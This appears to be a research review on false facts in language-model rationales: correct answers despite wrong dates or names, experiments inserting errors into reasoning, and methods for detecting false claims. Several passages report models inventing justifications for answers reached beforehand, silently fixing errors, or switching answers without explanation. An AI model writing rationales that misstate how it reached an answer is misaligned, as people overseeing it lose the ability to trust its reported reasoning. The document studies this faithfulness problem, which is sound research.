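An answer usually depends on less than its rationale states. To say which of two people is older, a model needs only the order of their birth years, so it can get both years wrong and still answer correctly. A false fact is also harmless if the true one would have led to the same answer, or if the model retracts it or never uses it. In other cases, the model guesses correctly, or recalls the answer from memory and invents a justification.

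### Wrong numbers in the right order

When asked whether Ivan Foster or Ian Paisley was born first, GPT-4 said Foster was born in 1934 and Paisley in 1926, and answered Paisley. Foster was born in 1943, so Ishii and colleagues counted this as a spurious correct answer. The nine-year error didn't change the answer because GPT-4's year for Foster would have had to be more than 17 years too early to put him before Paisley.

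If the error in a number is the stated value minus the true value, the order of two numbers flips when:

**error in the lower number − error in the higher number > true gap between them**

The top row of this table is GPT-4's answer, and the others are invented. The true gap is always 17 years.

| Year given for Foster | Year given for Paisley | Difference between the errors | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
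| 1934 | 1926 | 9 | Right |
| 1926 | 1926 | 17 | Tie |
| 1925 | 1926 | 18 | Wrong |
| 1970 | 1926 | −27 | Right |
| 1934 | 1936 | 19 | Wrong |
| 1963 | 1946 | 0 | Right |

An error of 27 years doesn't change the answer if it moves Foster's date further from Paisley's. Similarly, the bald eagle's false top speed was harmless because it made the eagle even slower compared with the bomber. But errors of nine and ten years can together reverse the order of two dates, although neither could alone.

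When a question asks for a comparison, errors in the same direction tend to cancel. GPT-4 had to identify which of two types of star has the higher absolute magnitude, a measure of brightness. It gave magnitudes of 1.5 and 2.0, but the reference values are 0.2 and 0.4. Each error was several times larger than the true gap of 0.2, but the order was still right because both numbers were too high by a similar amount.

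How often a false date leads to a wrong answer therefore depends heavily on the gap between the two birth years. Suppose a model gets Paisley's year right but Foster's wrong, and is equally likely to give any wrong year within 20 years of Foster's true one. It would wrongly put Foster first 7.5% of the time. If the two men had been born only two years apart, it would do so 45% of the time. False dates would look far more damaging on a test made up of close pairs, even if the model knew just as much.

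In Ishii and colleagues' 2Wiki sample, 16 of the 18 spurious correct answers involved comparing numbers or dates. They did not establish how far off GPT-4's wrong numbers usually are, and without that we can't predict how many answers in a new set of questions would still be correct despite wrong numbers.

A count can also be correct when the values behind it are wrong, as long as each value stays on the right side of the cut-off. In one of the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues examined, the model had to count how many numbers in a list were below 14. Its rationale included the false claim that every number except zero appears exactly twice. The two numbers it treated as equal are really about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was correct.

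### The wrong person with the right property

GPT-4 gave the correct birthplace for Ernest Gottlieb's father, although its rationale named the wrong man as the father. That man and the real father belonged to the same princely family, and both were born in Dessau. A rationale that names the wrong person can still lead to the right answer if that person shares the property the question asks about.

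A rationale can name the wrong person and still reach the right answer if that person shares the property the question depends on, which is more likely when the property is less specific. One question asked whether the director of *Aardram* or of *Land and Freedom* was older. GPT-4 named Sibi Malayil as the director of *Aardram*, when it was Suresh Unnithan. Both were born in 1956, so Ken Loach, who directed *Land and Freedom* and was born in 1936, was older either way. Another question asked whether the director of *Sioux Blood* came from the same country as a Canadian. GPT-4 credited the film to John Ford instead of John Waters, but both men were American, so the answer was still no.

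For some questions, a model can make almost any factual mistake in its rationale and still reach the right answer. For example, when asked whether the manga artist Ai Yazawa wrote both of two works, GPT-4 named the wrong author for one of them. Any name except Yazawa's would have led to the correct answer, "no".

These wrong names belonged to people who resembled the right ones. GPT-4 replaced a prince with a relative and a director with another director of the same age. If a model's mistakes are usually like this, more of its answers will still be right than if it picked names at random. But a resemblance is less likely to help when the question asks for something specific, such as a birthplace. This is probably why almost every false fact in the composition questions came with a wrong answer.

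### Luck and memory

A model can also be right by chance when there are only two possible answers. Part of one physics question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The model answered "down", reasoning that the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but the reason is that the mute adds mass.

If a false fact left a model guessing, the model would still be right half the time on a yes/no question and a quarter of the time on a question with four options. It would almost never guess correctly if the answer were an unfamiliar name or a large number.

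*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines correct answers with flawed solutions in mathematics, where guessing is usually hard. It classifies 131 flaws in solutions by a small model, a version of Qwen3-4B trained with an outcome reward. In 22 cases, an invalid method happened to produce the right number. The paper's example of this is cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, which is correct. Another 15 errors couldn't affect the result, such as finding that *x* is −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for its absolute value. More than half of the flaws were unproven assumptions or generalisations that turned out to be harmless, so a check for false statements might have missed them.

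The remaining 21 were "miracle steps", in which the right result appears without a valid derivation. In one problem, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the right pair without explaining where it came from. It checked that pair for only one number and declared the pair the only solution, making another calculation error on the way.

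The researchers suspected that the model could reach some answers without its reasoning. To test this, they made it answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. Across four sets of problems, these included the right answer 33% to 73% of the time. One set, from the AIME mathematics competition, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of problems whose solutions had other flaws.

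Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers during training, which would explain how a failed derivation could still end in the right answer. But having the right answer among 64 candidates is much weaker than having memorised it, and a model could also narrow down the candidates by working out part of the problem.

Something similar may have happened when Ishii and colleagues asked GPT-4 which war came before the founding of the place where Hideki Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, died. The place is Sugamo Prison, and the reference answer is the Second World War. GPT-4 named a nonexistent hospital as the place but gave the right war. Ishii and colleagues suggest that it had the answer in advance. The answer could also have been a guess, since the Second World War is the obvious choice for any question about Tojo and a war.

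### Facts that the answer doesn't use

Some false facts aren't needed for the argument. One physics question asked for the amplitude of a wave after it passed through a slab of material. The model calculated the amplitude correctly but added a false description of the transmitted wave. The mistake affected the wave's phase, which the question didn't ask about.

A model may also correct a false fact before using it. In another physics solution, the model wrongly stated that a quantity called the Choi rank was one in a particular case. Several steps later, it calculated the rank correctly and based its answer on that value.

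Corrections aren't always visible. In the earlier triangle example, the model replaced its wrong hypotenuse with the right one without comment. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, call this "silent bypass" to distinguish it from open self-correction.

Even a fact that seems relevant may not have helped the model find the answer. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. The model then answered 26.2% of SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly, compared with 20.6% without reasoning and about 28% with its real reasoning. Many of its right answers therefore didn't require any of the facts in its real reasoning, true or false.

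### What the errors did in 237 physics solutions

Yeadon and colleagues' physics study shows how common some of these cases are. The models made the errors themselves, rather than researchers inserting them. The study used 79 questions from a set of 228, after the researchers removed those that had images, were multiple-choice, tested only recall or had no clear answer.

They also corrected the benchmark's own answers where needed, having found 16 wrong or physically defective ones among the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

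Of the 107 solutions with a false step, 24 still had a right answer. The researchers classified the first error in each of those 24 by its role in the solution:

| Role of the error | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, or made while exploring an approach | 8 | The Choi rank |
| In a supplementary claim | 7 | The description of the transmitted wave |
| Numerical or algebraic, without changing the result | 7 | An extra factor that cancelled out |
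| Load-bearing | 2 | The violin mute and the count of numbers below 14 |

The model mistakenly put an extra factor into two sums. The factor could only be 1 or −1, and it appeared twice in the final expression. Either value multiplied by itself is 1, so the mistake didn't change the answer.

Only two of the 24 errors left a solution with no valid argument for its answer. The seven numerical errors may also have been in steps leading to the answer, but the result happened not to change. Including these, as many as nine errors were in steps that the argument used.

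These errors include faulty logic and algebra as well as false facts, so the proportions may differ for rationales about people and events. GPT-4's answers to Ishii and colleagues' questions included very few facts that the conclusion didn't depend on, because the prompt asked for only the facts behind each answer. When those answers were right despite a false fact, it was mostly because the error was too small to change the conclusion or because GPT-4 named the wrong person but that person also had the relevant property.

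The counts are also uncertain. The physicists and the language models that checked the solutions agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time. When both found an error, they placed it at the same step only 51% of the time. The lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 solutions. The checkers could also see the correct answer, which may have made them less likely to notice subtle errors in solutions that reached it. And because the checkers recorded only the first error, a solution in the "repaired" group could contain a more serious one later.

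### Most errors in long traces lead nowhere

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) traced what happened to every error they found in much longer reasoning. They analyzed answers from three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) and two other models (Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3). The questions came from AIME and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

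Language models did the labelling in three stages:

1. They divided each trace into steps, usually one sentence each.
2. They linked each step to the earlier steps it drew on.
3. They judged whether each reasoning step was logically correct, given the steps linked to it.

An error was "unused" if no chain of links led from it to an answer. Otherwise, the chain led to either a right answer or a wrong one.

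| Models | Unused | Fed a right answer | Fed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, published average | 79.6% | 6.0% | 14.4% |
| Reasoning models, all errors combined | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| Other models, all errors combined | 44.0% | 13.5% | 42.5% |

The published average weights each combination of model and question set equally, although GPT-oss-120B made 61 errors on AIME and QwQ-32B made 3,398 on GPQA. The other two rows, calculated from the published counts, weight each error equally.

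The researchers checked 30 unused errors by hand. Three were mislabelled because a link was missing. In 12 cases, the model had abandoned the approach, and in 10 it had corrected the error. Three more depended on an assumption that the model later rejected. Only two were irrelevant facts, so such errors seem much rarer in these traces than abandoned or corrected ones.

One model gave the mass of a group of atoms as 31, then checked and corrected it to 45 before choosing an answer. Models checked individual steps like this about 19 times per trace and a final answer about six times.

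Question format also seems to matter. Among errors that contributed to an answer, the share that contributed to a correct one was higher on multiple-choice GPQA than on AIME for three of the five models. For GPT-oss-120B, it was 31% on GPQA and 9% on AIME. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of options, which makes it easier to choose correctly after a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 showed little difference, and QwQ-32B showed the opposite pattern, though it had only 25 such errors on AIME.

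The finding that most errors went unused is more reliable than the split of the used errors between right and wrong answers. When the researchers used a different language model to label DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the unused share barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share used to reach a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, and the share used to reach a right answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. The researchers also checked 153 of the labeled errors by hand and found that 61% were clearly wrong, 19% were somewhat wrong and 20% were not wrong.

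"Unused" describes only the written argument. An abandoned step stays in the model's context and could still influence what it writes next.

### Why 14.4% and 78% don't conflict

In the physics study, 78% of solutions with an error had a wrong answer, but in *ReasoningFlow* only 14.4% of erroneous steps led to one. The physics figure includes every solution with both an error and a wrong answer, even if the recorded error had nothing to do with the answer, whereas the *ReasoningFlow* figure includes only steps linked to a wrong answer.

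Suppose 100 traces contain ten errors each, and 78 of the traces end in a wrong answer. If two of the errors in each of those 78 traces contribute to the wrong answer, then 15.6% of all errors (156 of 1,000) lead to a wrong answer, even though 78% of the traces end in one. Ten errors per trace is realistic, since QwQ-32B averaged about 17 on GPQA.

The physics solutions were also much shorter. They typically had 10 to 13 steps and were written as finished answers, so they probably left out most of the dead ends. QwQ-32B's traces on AIME averaged 456 steps, including dead ends. Excluding unused errors, about two thirds of the errors in the reasoning models' traces contributed to a wrong answer, which is much closer to the physics figure.

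## Does the false fact cause the wrong answer?

A false fact sometimes causes the wrong answer. When researchers insert an error into a model's reasoning, the answer changes in a few percent to more than half of cases, depending on the task, the model and the error. But most of these experiments use wrong numbers or faulty arguments rather than false background facts. There is little evidence on how often a model's own false facts cause its wrong answers.

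### Three explanations

In the Thomas Greenhill example, the model wrote that he was the illegitimate son of Joshua Reynolds and wrongly answered that his parents had violated monogamy. The model may have inferred the answer from the false fact. Or it may have had almost no information about Greenhill and guessed both the parents and the answer. Or it may have reached "yes" before it wrote anything and then generated parents to match, much as models in the snowballing experiments justified answers they had already given.

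These explanations predict different results if someone changes the rationale and lets the model answer again:

| Explanation | Delete the false fact | Replace it with the true one | Ask for the answer with no rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false fact misled the model | Right more often | Right more often | Right more often |
| The model knew too little about the topic | Still a guess | Possibly right, because the correction supplies what the model didn't know | Still a guess |
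| The model settled on the answer first | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer |

Replacing the false fact with the true one is the most obvious test, but it doesn't separate the first two explanations well. A model with no information about Greenhill would probably answer correctly once the rationale named his married parents, even if the sentence about Reynolds hadn't caused the original error. Both explanations can also be true at once, since a model that lacks the true fact may generate a false one, which then leads to the wrong answer.

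Most researchers have tested this by inserting an error into reasoning that was correct up to that point. If the answer changes, the model was not already committed to its original answer. Such a change shows that an error can mislead a model, but not that the model's own errors usually do.

### Mistakes in short chains of thought

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) reports an early test of this kind. The researchers tested a now-obsolete model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model rewrote one sentence of each chain of thought to contain a mistake. The researchers then deleted everything after that sentence and had the original model continue from there and answer.

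One question was about a fictional people, the Huhulians. If 30% of them own a television and 24% of those own at least four, what share own at least four televisions? The answer is 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, so the model calculated 6%. That wasn't an option, and the model picked 4.67%, although the right answer was slightly closer to 6%.

The last column of this table is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over different positions of the mistake in the chain:

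| Question set | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 23% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 21% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 20% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 15% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 11% |
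| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 7% |

Mistakes mattered least on questions the model could answer without reasoning. On ARC Easy, it seems to have had the answer from the start, as the third explanation predicts. On algebra questions, a mistake changed about half the answers, because the model needed the earlier steps to work out the later ones.

The four science and misconception sets depend most on background facts, and their figures are between 7% and 20%. But Lanham and colleagues didn't separate false facts from other mistakes. They estimated that at least 80% of the inserted sentences contained a plausible mistake, so some may have contained none, which could lower the figures. The model also wrote a new continuation each time, which could change some answers by chance and raise the figures.

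For models of other sizes, the researchers measured how often a model's answer with reasoning differed from its answer without it, because this had ranked the tasks in much the same order as inserting mistakes. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. Larger models may therefore be less vulnerable to mistakes on a given question, because they depend less on the written steps. They may be just as vulnerable on questions that are hard for them, since in a separate test on addition, the models relied more on their reasoning when the sums were harder.

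#### When models recover

A changed answer isn't necessarily wrong. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how often models still reached the right answer after an error. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, changed one number, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They checked by hand that the number mattered, so that a right answer meant the model had recovered from the error.

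GPT-4's recovery rate depended on which number they changed. The ranges cover four sets of problems:

| Inserted error | Right answers |
|---|---|
| A number miscopied from the question or an earlier step | 95% to 99% |
| A wrong result for a new calculation | 74% to 79% |
| The same wrong result in two places | 26% to 54% |

A model can correct a miscopied number by looking back at the original. It can correct a wrong calculation by redoing it, but is less likely to do so if the wrong result appears twice and looks established. A false fact about the world may be harder to correct than either error. The question usually contains neither the true fact nor the means to work it out, so the model would have to remember it.

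The models also recovered less often from small errors than from large ones. GPT-4 recovered in 73% to 79% of cases when the researchers added 1 to a number, and in 94% to 100% when they added 101. The rate rose from 58% to 68% up to 83% to 97% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 32% to 62% up to 79% to 93% for Llama 3 70B. If the same is true of facts, a birth year that is wrong by a decade is more likely to cause a wrong answer than one that is wrong by a millennium. This would matter because fabricated facts tend to be plausible.

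The models recovered from inserted errors in different ways. After a line stating that three spiders have 3 × 8 = 22 legs, GPT-4 might apologise and redo the calculation. Claude 3 Opus usually gave the right answer without showing how it had corrected the error. When the inserted number was off by 1, Claude openly corrected it in at most 5% of cases.

### Errors in longer reasoning traces

Reasoning models have more opportunity to correct themselves, but an early error can still greatly reduce their accuracy. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied two small reasoning models on competition mathematics. They defined the first step as everything before the word "Alternatively", which tends to mark a change of approach, and had the model answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, accuracy after the full trace was 40% lower on average.

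That is only a correlation. A first step could also count as wrong just because the model hadn't got far enough to find the answer, even if the step contained no false statement.

To test cause and effect, Liao and colleagues then took the summary of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace. In a second version, they also changed any remaining mention of the result by 1 or 10. With the altered version instead of the correct one, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. But the altered number was the answer itself, so the models only had to copy it to be wrong. A false background fact would leave them more steps in which to notice the error.

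*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a similar effect in three reasoning models. In a test with 45,000 samples, hints inserted into the models' traces reliably changed their answers. Together, these results show that models don't always choose an answer first and then write the trace to fit it.

#### Whole arguments with a flaw

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserted longer passages of flawed reasoning. OpenAI's o3 wrote an argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems, in fields from programming to law. The flaw could be a logical fallacy, a miscalculation or a misreading of the question. Twelve open-weight reasoning models then continued from these arguments as if they had written them.

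A case passed if the inserted argument changed the model's answer or the conclusion of its reasoning, and the model never switched position without explanation. Only 50.3% of cases passed. The pass rate was 24% for programming, 28% for mathematics and 70% for legal questions. Across models, it ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B.

In the other 49.7% of cases, the error was not harmless. Most of these cases failed because the model switched position without explaining why, for example by continuing from the flawed argument and then giving a different answer. A model that identified the flaw and kept its original answer would also fail, because the argument had changed nothing. The results do show that a flawed argument often has some influence on the answer without determining it.

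Training may affect this. In two model families, versions with added reinforcement learning passed 10 to 14 percentage points less often than versions without it. Han and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards a right final answer even if the reasoning doesn't lead to it.

### False facts instead of faulty sums

None of these experiments isolates the effect of false background facts. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) reports a closer test, in which researchers altered claims about functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts. Altering a claim in the trace changed 1% to 11% of answers, depending on the model and task, while altering the corresponding information in the question changed 16% to 78%.

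Replacing an entire trace changed about 30% of the answers that had been right, but individual claims had little effect, whether the model had copied them from the question or worked them out. This is probably because the question described the molecule, so the model could still use the correct information there. The question about Greenhill doesn't name his parents, so a false claim about them could have more influence.

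False statements about the world in a model's input can override what the model has learned. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, planted false capitals, currencies and authors in short texts, then asked models about them. Even when the models had previously given the true answer, all but the smallest of the standard transformers repeated the false one at least 93% of the time in the longer texts. But the prompt told the models to answer only from the text, so they were partly following an instruction that a model reading its own rationale doesn't get.

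### Related facts and meaningless text

Another approach is to test whether the facts in a rationale help a model find the right answer. If they have no effect when true, they are unlikely to do much harm when false. The "Let me think." filler that Gekhman and colleagues put in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning gives a baseline for this, since it contains no facts:

| Question set | No reasoning | Filler | Real reasoning |
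|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | About 28% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | About 57% |

Filler alone therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement on SimpleQA-Verified and nearly nine tenths on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less, which suggests the benefit came from the extra computation the model does when it processes more text. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, and adding more made the results worse. In the 2023 experiments by Lanham and colleagues, rows of dots did not improve results, perhaps because that model had not been trained in long reasoning.

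In one case, the model was asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, it answered 2019. With reasoning, it gave the right year, 2018, although the trace contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to search. The model also answered 2018 when given filler of the same length.

The facts may still matter. If true facts help and false ones hurt, the two effects would partly cancel out in average accuracy.

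To test the effect of the facts themselves, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them from each trace and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then switched reasoning off and gave the model the question with either the remaining facts or, for comparison, a meaningless sentence repeated to the same length. The model was considerably more likely to find the right answer within a given number of attempts when it had the facts, and the facts alone recovered most of the benefit of reasoning on this measure.

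For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. It correctly named Birendra when given the facts from its own trace, which listed the earlier kings, but named the seventh king when given meaningless text instead.

A list of facts might still contain the right answer, which would make the test too easy. Another version therefore left out every fact that contained the answer. The advantage over meaningless text shrank but remained considerable.

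Both the content of the facts and the extra computation help. If true facts about a topic make the right answer easier to recall, false ones could plausibly do the same for a wrong answer. But Gekhman and colleagues didn't test this by replacing true facts with false ones, and their comparison of clean and hallucinated traces shows only an association.

### Are inserted errors like a model's own?

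The insertion experiments may not show how a model handles its own errors, because it may treat someone else's differently. There is some evidence for this. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten random characters earlier in the text, Claude 3 Opus recovered from 99–100% of the inserted errors, up from 62–70%. The typos didn't affect the mathematics, but they may have made the text look unreliable. An inserted sentence in an unfamiliar style could have a similar effect.

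The models in that experiment had also solved every problem correctly before the researchers inserted errors, so they had the knowledge they needed to recover. A model that fabricates a fact because it doesn't know the true one has less knowledge to correct the error with. For both reasons, inserted errors could be less harmful than natural ones.

Other differences have the opposite effect. Researchers usually insert errors where the answer depends on them, whereas most natural errors in long traces don't affect the answer. Inserted and natural errors can also differ in kind. Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty solutions that GPT-4 had written without interference and found that seven contained the kind of error they had been inserting, a calculation error that carries through later steps. They take this as preliminary evidence that their inserted errors are realistic, but about nine in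 ten of the faulty solutions had other kinds of errors instead.

Liao and colleagues also tested errors that a model had made on its own. They collected opening steps written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and kept 53 from which neither it nor a larger model could reach the right answer. They then gave these steps to eight reasoning models. Seven scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower than when they started from scratch. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did equally well both ways.

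Those losses are far smaller than the 34 and 66 points from the altered results, even though the researchers had chosen steps that were hard to recover from. The comparison isn't exact, because the problems were harder and the best model solved only 47% of them, so there was less accuracy to lose. Still, the large effect of inserting a wrong result is not a reliable estimate of the effect of natural errors.

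### Correcting a model's own false fact

The most direct test would be to correct one false fact the model wrote itself, leave everything before it unchanged, and generate the answer again. No published experiment seems to do this with the controls needed to separate the three explanations.

Lu and colleagues came closest to testing this, with their questions about internet protocols. They inserted corrections before, at or after the first false claim in a trace and let the model continue. The models accepted 71.8% of the corrections but reversed the false outcome in only 22.5% of cases. Earlier corrections had more effect than later ones.

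The 22.5% could be too low or too high an estimate of how often a false fact led to the wrong answer. It could be too low because the failed traces contained about seven false claims on average, so after one correction, another false claim could still lead to the same wrong answer. In some cases, the model also rejected the correction and made up something new. The estimate could be too high because a correction supplies knowledge as well as removing an error.

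In a second experiment, Sadi and colleagues controlled for this using 111 answers to SimpleQA questions in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one in one version and with a different wrong one in another. The model then rewrote everything that followed.

Replacing the false fact with the right one lowered the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, but replacing it with a different false fact lowered the share just as much. The drop is therefore not strong evidence that the original fact caused the later errors. Among the 97 answers where the model continued in both versions, 45% had a later error after the right fact and 39% after the false one, a difference that could easily be chance. When asked the questions separately, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly.

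These results best fit the second explanation, that the models knew too little about the subject to continue accurately, whatever the first fact was. Some of the improvement probably came from selection, because the researchers had picked answers in which the model built on its error, and a fresh attempt might not do so. The experiment also reversed the order of a rationale, since the researchers replaced the fact that answered the question and counted errors in the claims after it.

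A full test would need several versions of each rationale. For Greenhill, researchers could keep Reynolds as the father, delete the sentence about him, substitute another unmarried father, or give the real parents, and have the model answer many times from each version. If deleting the sentence made "no" much more common, the false claim about Reynolds had misled the model. If only giving the real parents helped, the model had probably lacked that information. If it kept answering "yes" even when given the real parents, its answer had probably been determined before it wrote about them.

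## How can false facts in a rationale be detected?

The most direct way to find false facts is to split a rationale into separate claims and check each one against outside evidence. Other methods look for signs of model uncertainty without using outside evidence, but they tend to miss falsehoods that the model produces consistently. Many detectors mainly evaluate the final answer, so they can miss a false fact in a rationale that reaches the correct answer.

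### Checking one rationale claim by claim

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, give the example of a question about who the girl is in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns". The reference answer is Lisa Stelly, but the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B answered Amanda Kessel. In its trace, the model placed the song on the album *American Idiot* instead of *21st Century Breakdown*, and described Kessel as a fan with a connection to the band and as the girlfriend of a band member's friend.

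The usual procedure for checking a rationale has five steps, each of which can introduce errors: splitting the rationale into claims, rewriting each claim to make sense on its own, searching for evidence, judging whether the evidence supports the claim, and combining the verdicts.

Splitting sentences into separate claims matters here because one sentence says both that "21 Guns" is a Green Day song, which is true, and that it comes from *American Idiot*, which is false. A checker that keeps the two claims together may accept both because it finds evidence for the first. Conversely, one of the 40 unsupported steps that Jacovi and colleagues checked by hand combined two true claims, but the evidence supported only one, so the whole step counted as unsupported. Reasoning traces also contain guesses, such as "Maybe a fan who was part of the video shoot?", and a checker has to decide whether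 these are claims.

The next stage turns "She was a fan" into "Amanda Kessel was a fan of Green Day". But rewriting software could instead replace "she" with "the girl in the '21 Guns' video", which would make the sentence a claim about Lisa Stelly that might be true.

The checker then searches for evidence. For REVEAL, software retrieved three Wikipedia paragraphs per step, two by similarity of meaning and one by shared words. A search for Amanda Kessel will mostly find pages about the American ice hockey player, which are unlikely to mention the video. An encyclopedia may not cover the cast of a music video.

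With good evidence, the verdicts would be roughly these:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "21 Guns" is a Green Day song | An article about the song | Supported |
| "21 Guns" is from the album *American Idiot* | The same article, which names *21st Century Breakdown* | Contradicted |
| The girl in the video is Amanda Kessel | A cast list with Lisa Stelly's name, if the search finds one | Contradicted, or unknown without the list |
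| Amanda Kessel was the girlfriend of a band member's friend | Pages about the ice hockey player | Unknown |

Even the album claim could mislead a checker, because "21 Guns" features in a stage musical also called *American Idiot*, and a paragraph about the musical might seem to support the claim. A claim without supporting evidence isn't necessarily false, but Yu and colleagues count it as a failure if the task requires the model to rely on a supplied document.

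Finally, the checker has to combine these verdicts into one for the whole rationale. Under the REVEAL rules, one incorrect step makes the whole rationale incorrect, unless that step is irrelevant to the question. The album is arguably irrelevant, since the girl in the video is the same whichever album the song is on. The language models that Jacovi and colleagues tested could not make this distinction and labelled nearly every step relevant.

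The rule also makes false alarms more likely as the number of claims grows. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 34% of rationales with eight claims, all true.

### How accurate are automatic checkers?

In 2024, Jacovi and colleagues used REVEAL to test several checkers, all based on models that are now obsolete. The scores below are macro-F1. For each possible verdict, F1 combines how often the checker is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when it should. Macro-F1 is the average over the verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

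| Checker | One step: supported or not | One step: supported, contradicted or neither | Whole rationale: single verdict | Whole rationale: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 50.4 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 66.0 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| T5 model trained to compare statements with evidence | 88.4 | 55.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
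| FacTool, a fact-checking system based on GPT-3 | 71.1 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The T5 model, with only 11 billion parameters, was best at recognising supported claims. It did much worse at separating contradicted claims from those with too little evidence, which a checker must do to identify false facts. The checkers also received the evidence and the rewritten steps ready-made, so the scores for single steps measure only the judging stage.

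Checking step by step raised the scores for whole rationales by 13 to 36 points. About 80% of the rationales were incorrect, and a checker that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 44. Three of the four models scored below that when they gave a single verdict, largely because they accepted too many faulty rationales. The step-by-step scores cover logical errors as well as unsupported facts.

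Newer models don't seem to have published REVEAL scores. The closest recent results are in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which used moral judgments about situations shown in pictures. It inserted errors into the reasoning and tested whether six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could detect them. The models detected invented details in 50% to 88% of cases. They could compare the reasoning with the picture, so the task required no search and tested grounding more than world knowledge.

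### Methods that need no outside source

#### Repeated samples

Another way to check a claim is to have the model answer the same question many times and see whether the claim recurs. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, does this. In one version, a second model estimates the probability that each new sample contradicts the claim, and the claim's score is the average:

**score = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n**

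A high score suggests that the claim is false. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption behind such methods, which is that a model should give consistent responses when it knows the answer and varied ones when it doesn't.

Repeated sampling can help detect false facts that a model guesses, but not those it has learned and gives consistently. Suppose a model hasn't learned who Thomas Greenhill's father was and picks from ten plausible names at random. If its rationale names Joshua Reynolds, only about 2 of 20 new samples will give the same name. But if the model has learned the wrong name and gives it 95% of the time, about 19 of the 20 will match, just as they would for a true fact it had learned well.

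*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. The correct answer, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in only 1 of 20 samples. If the other 19 had all named the same wrong film, SelfCheckGPT would have rated that answer as almost certainly correct.

Training may make such cases more common. Atmakuru and Goyal found that rewarding correct answers can strengthen false facts in the reasoning, and those facts should then recur in more samples.

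Background facts are also harder to compare than final answers. Another rationale about "21 Guns" might not mention an album, in which case it provides no evidence either way.

#### Asking about the claim separately

A model can also check its own claim in a new session, without the original question or rationale. In the snowballing experiment, GPT-4 recognised most of its own false claims this way. This should work when the surrounding text caused the error, or when the model invented a fact to support an answer it had already given. It won't help much if the model lacks the true fact or has learned a false one. The experiment tested only false claims, so it doesn't show how often a model would reject its own true ones.

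#### Internal states

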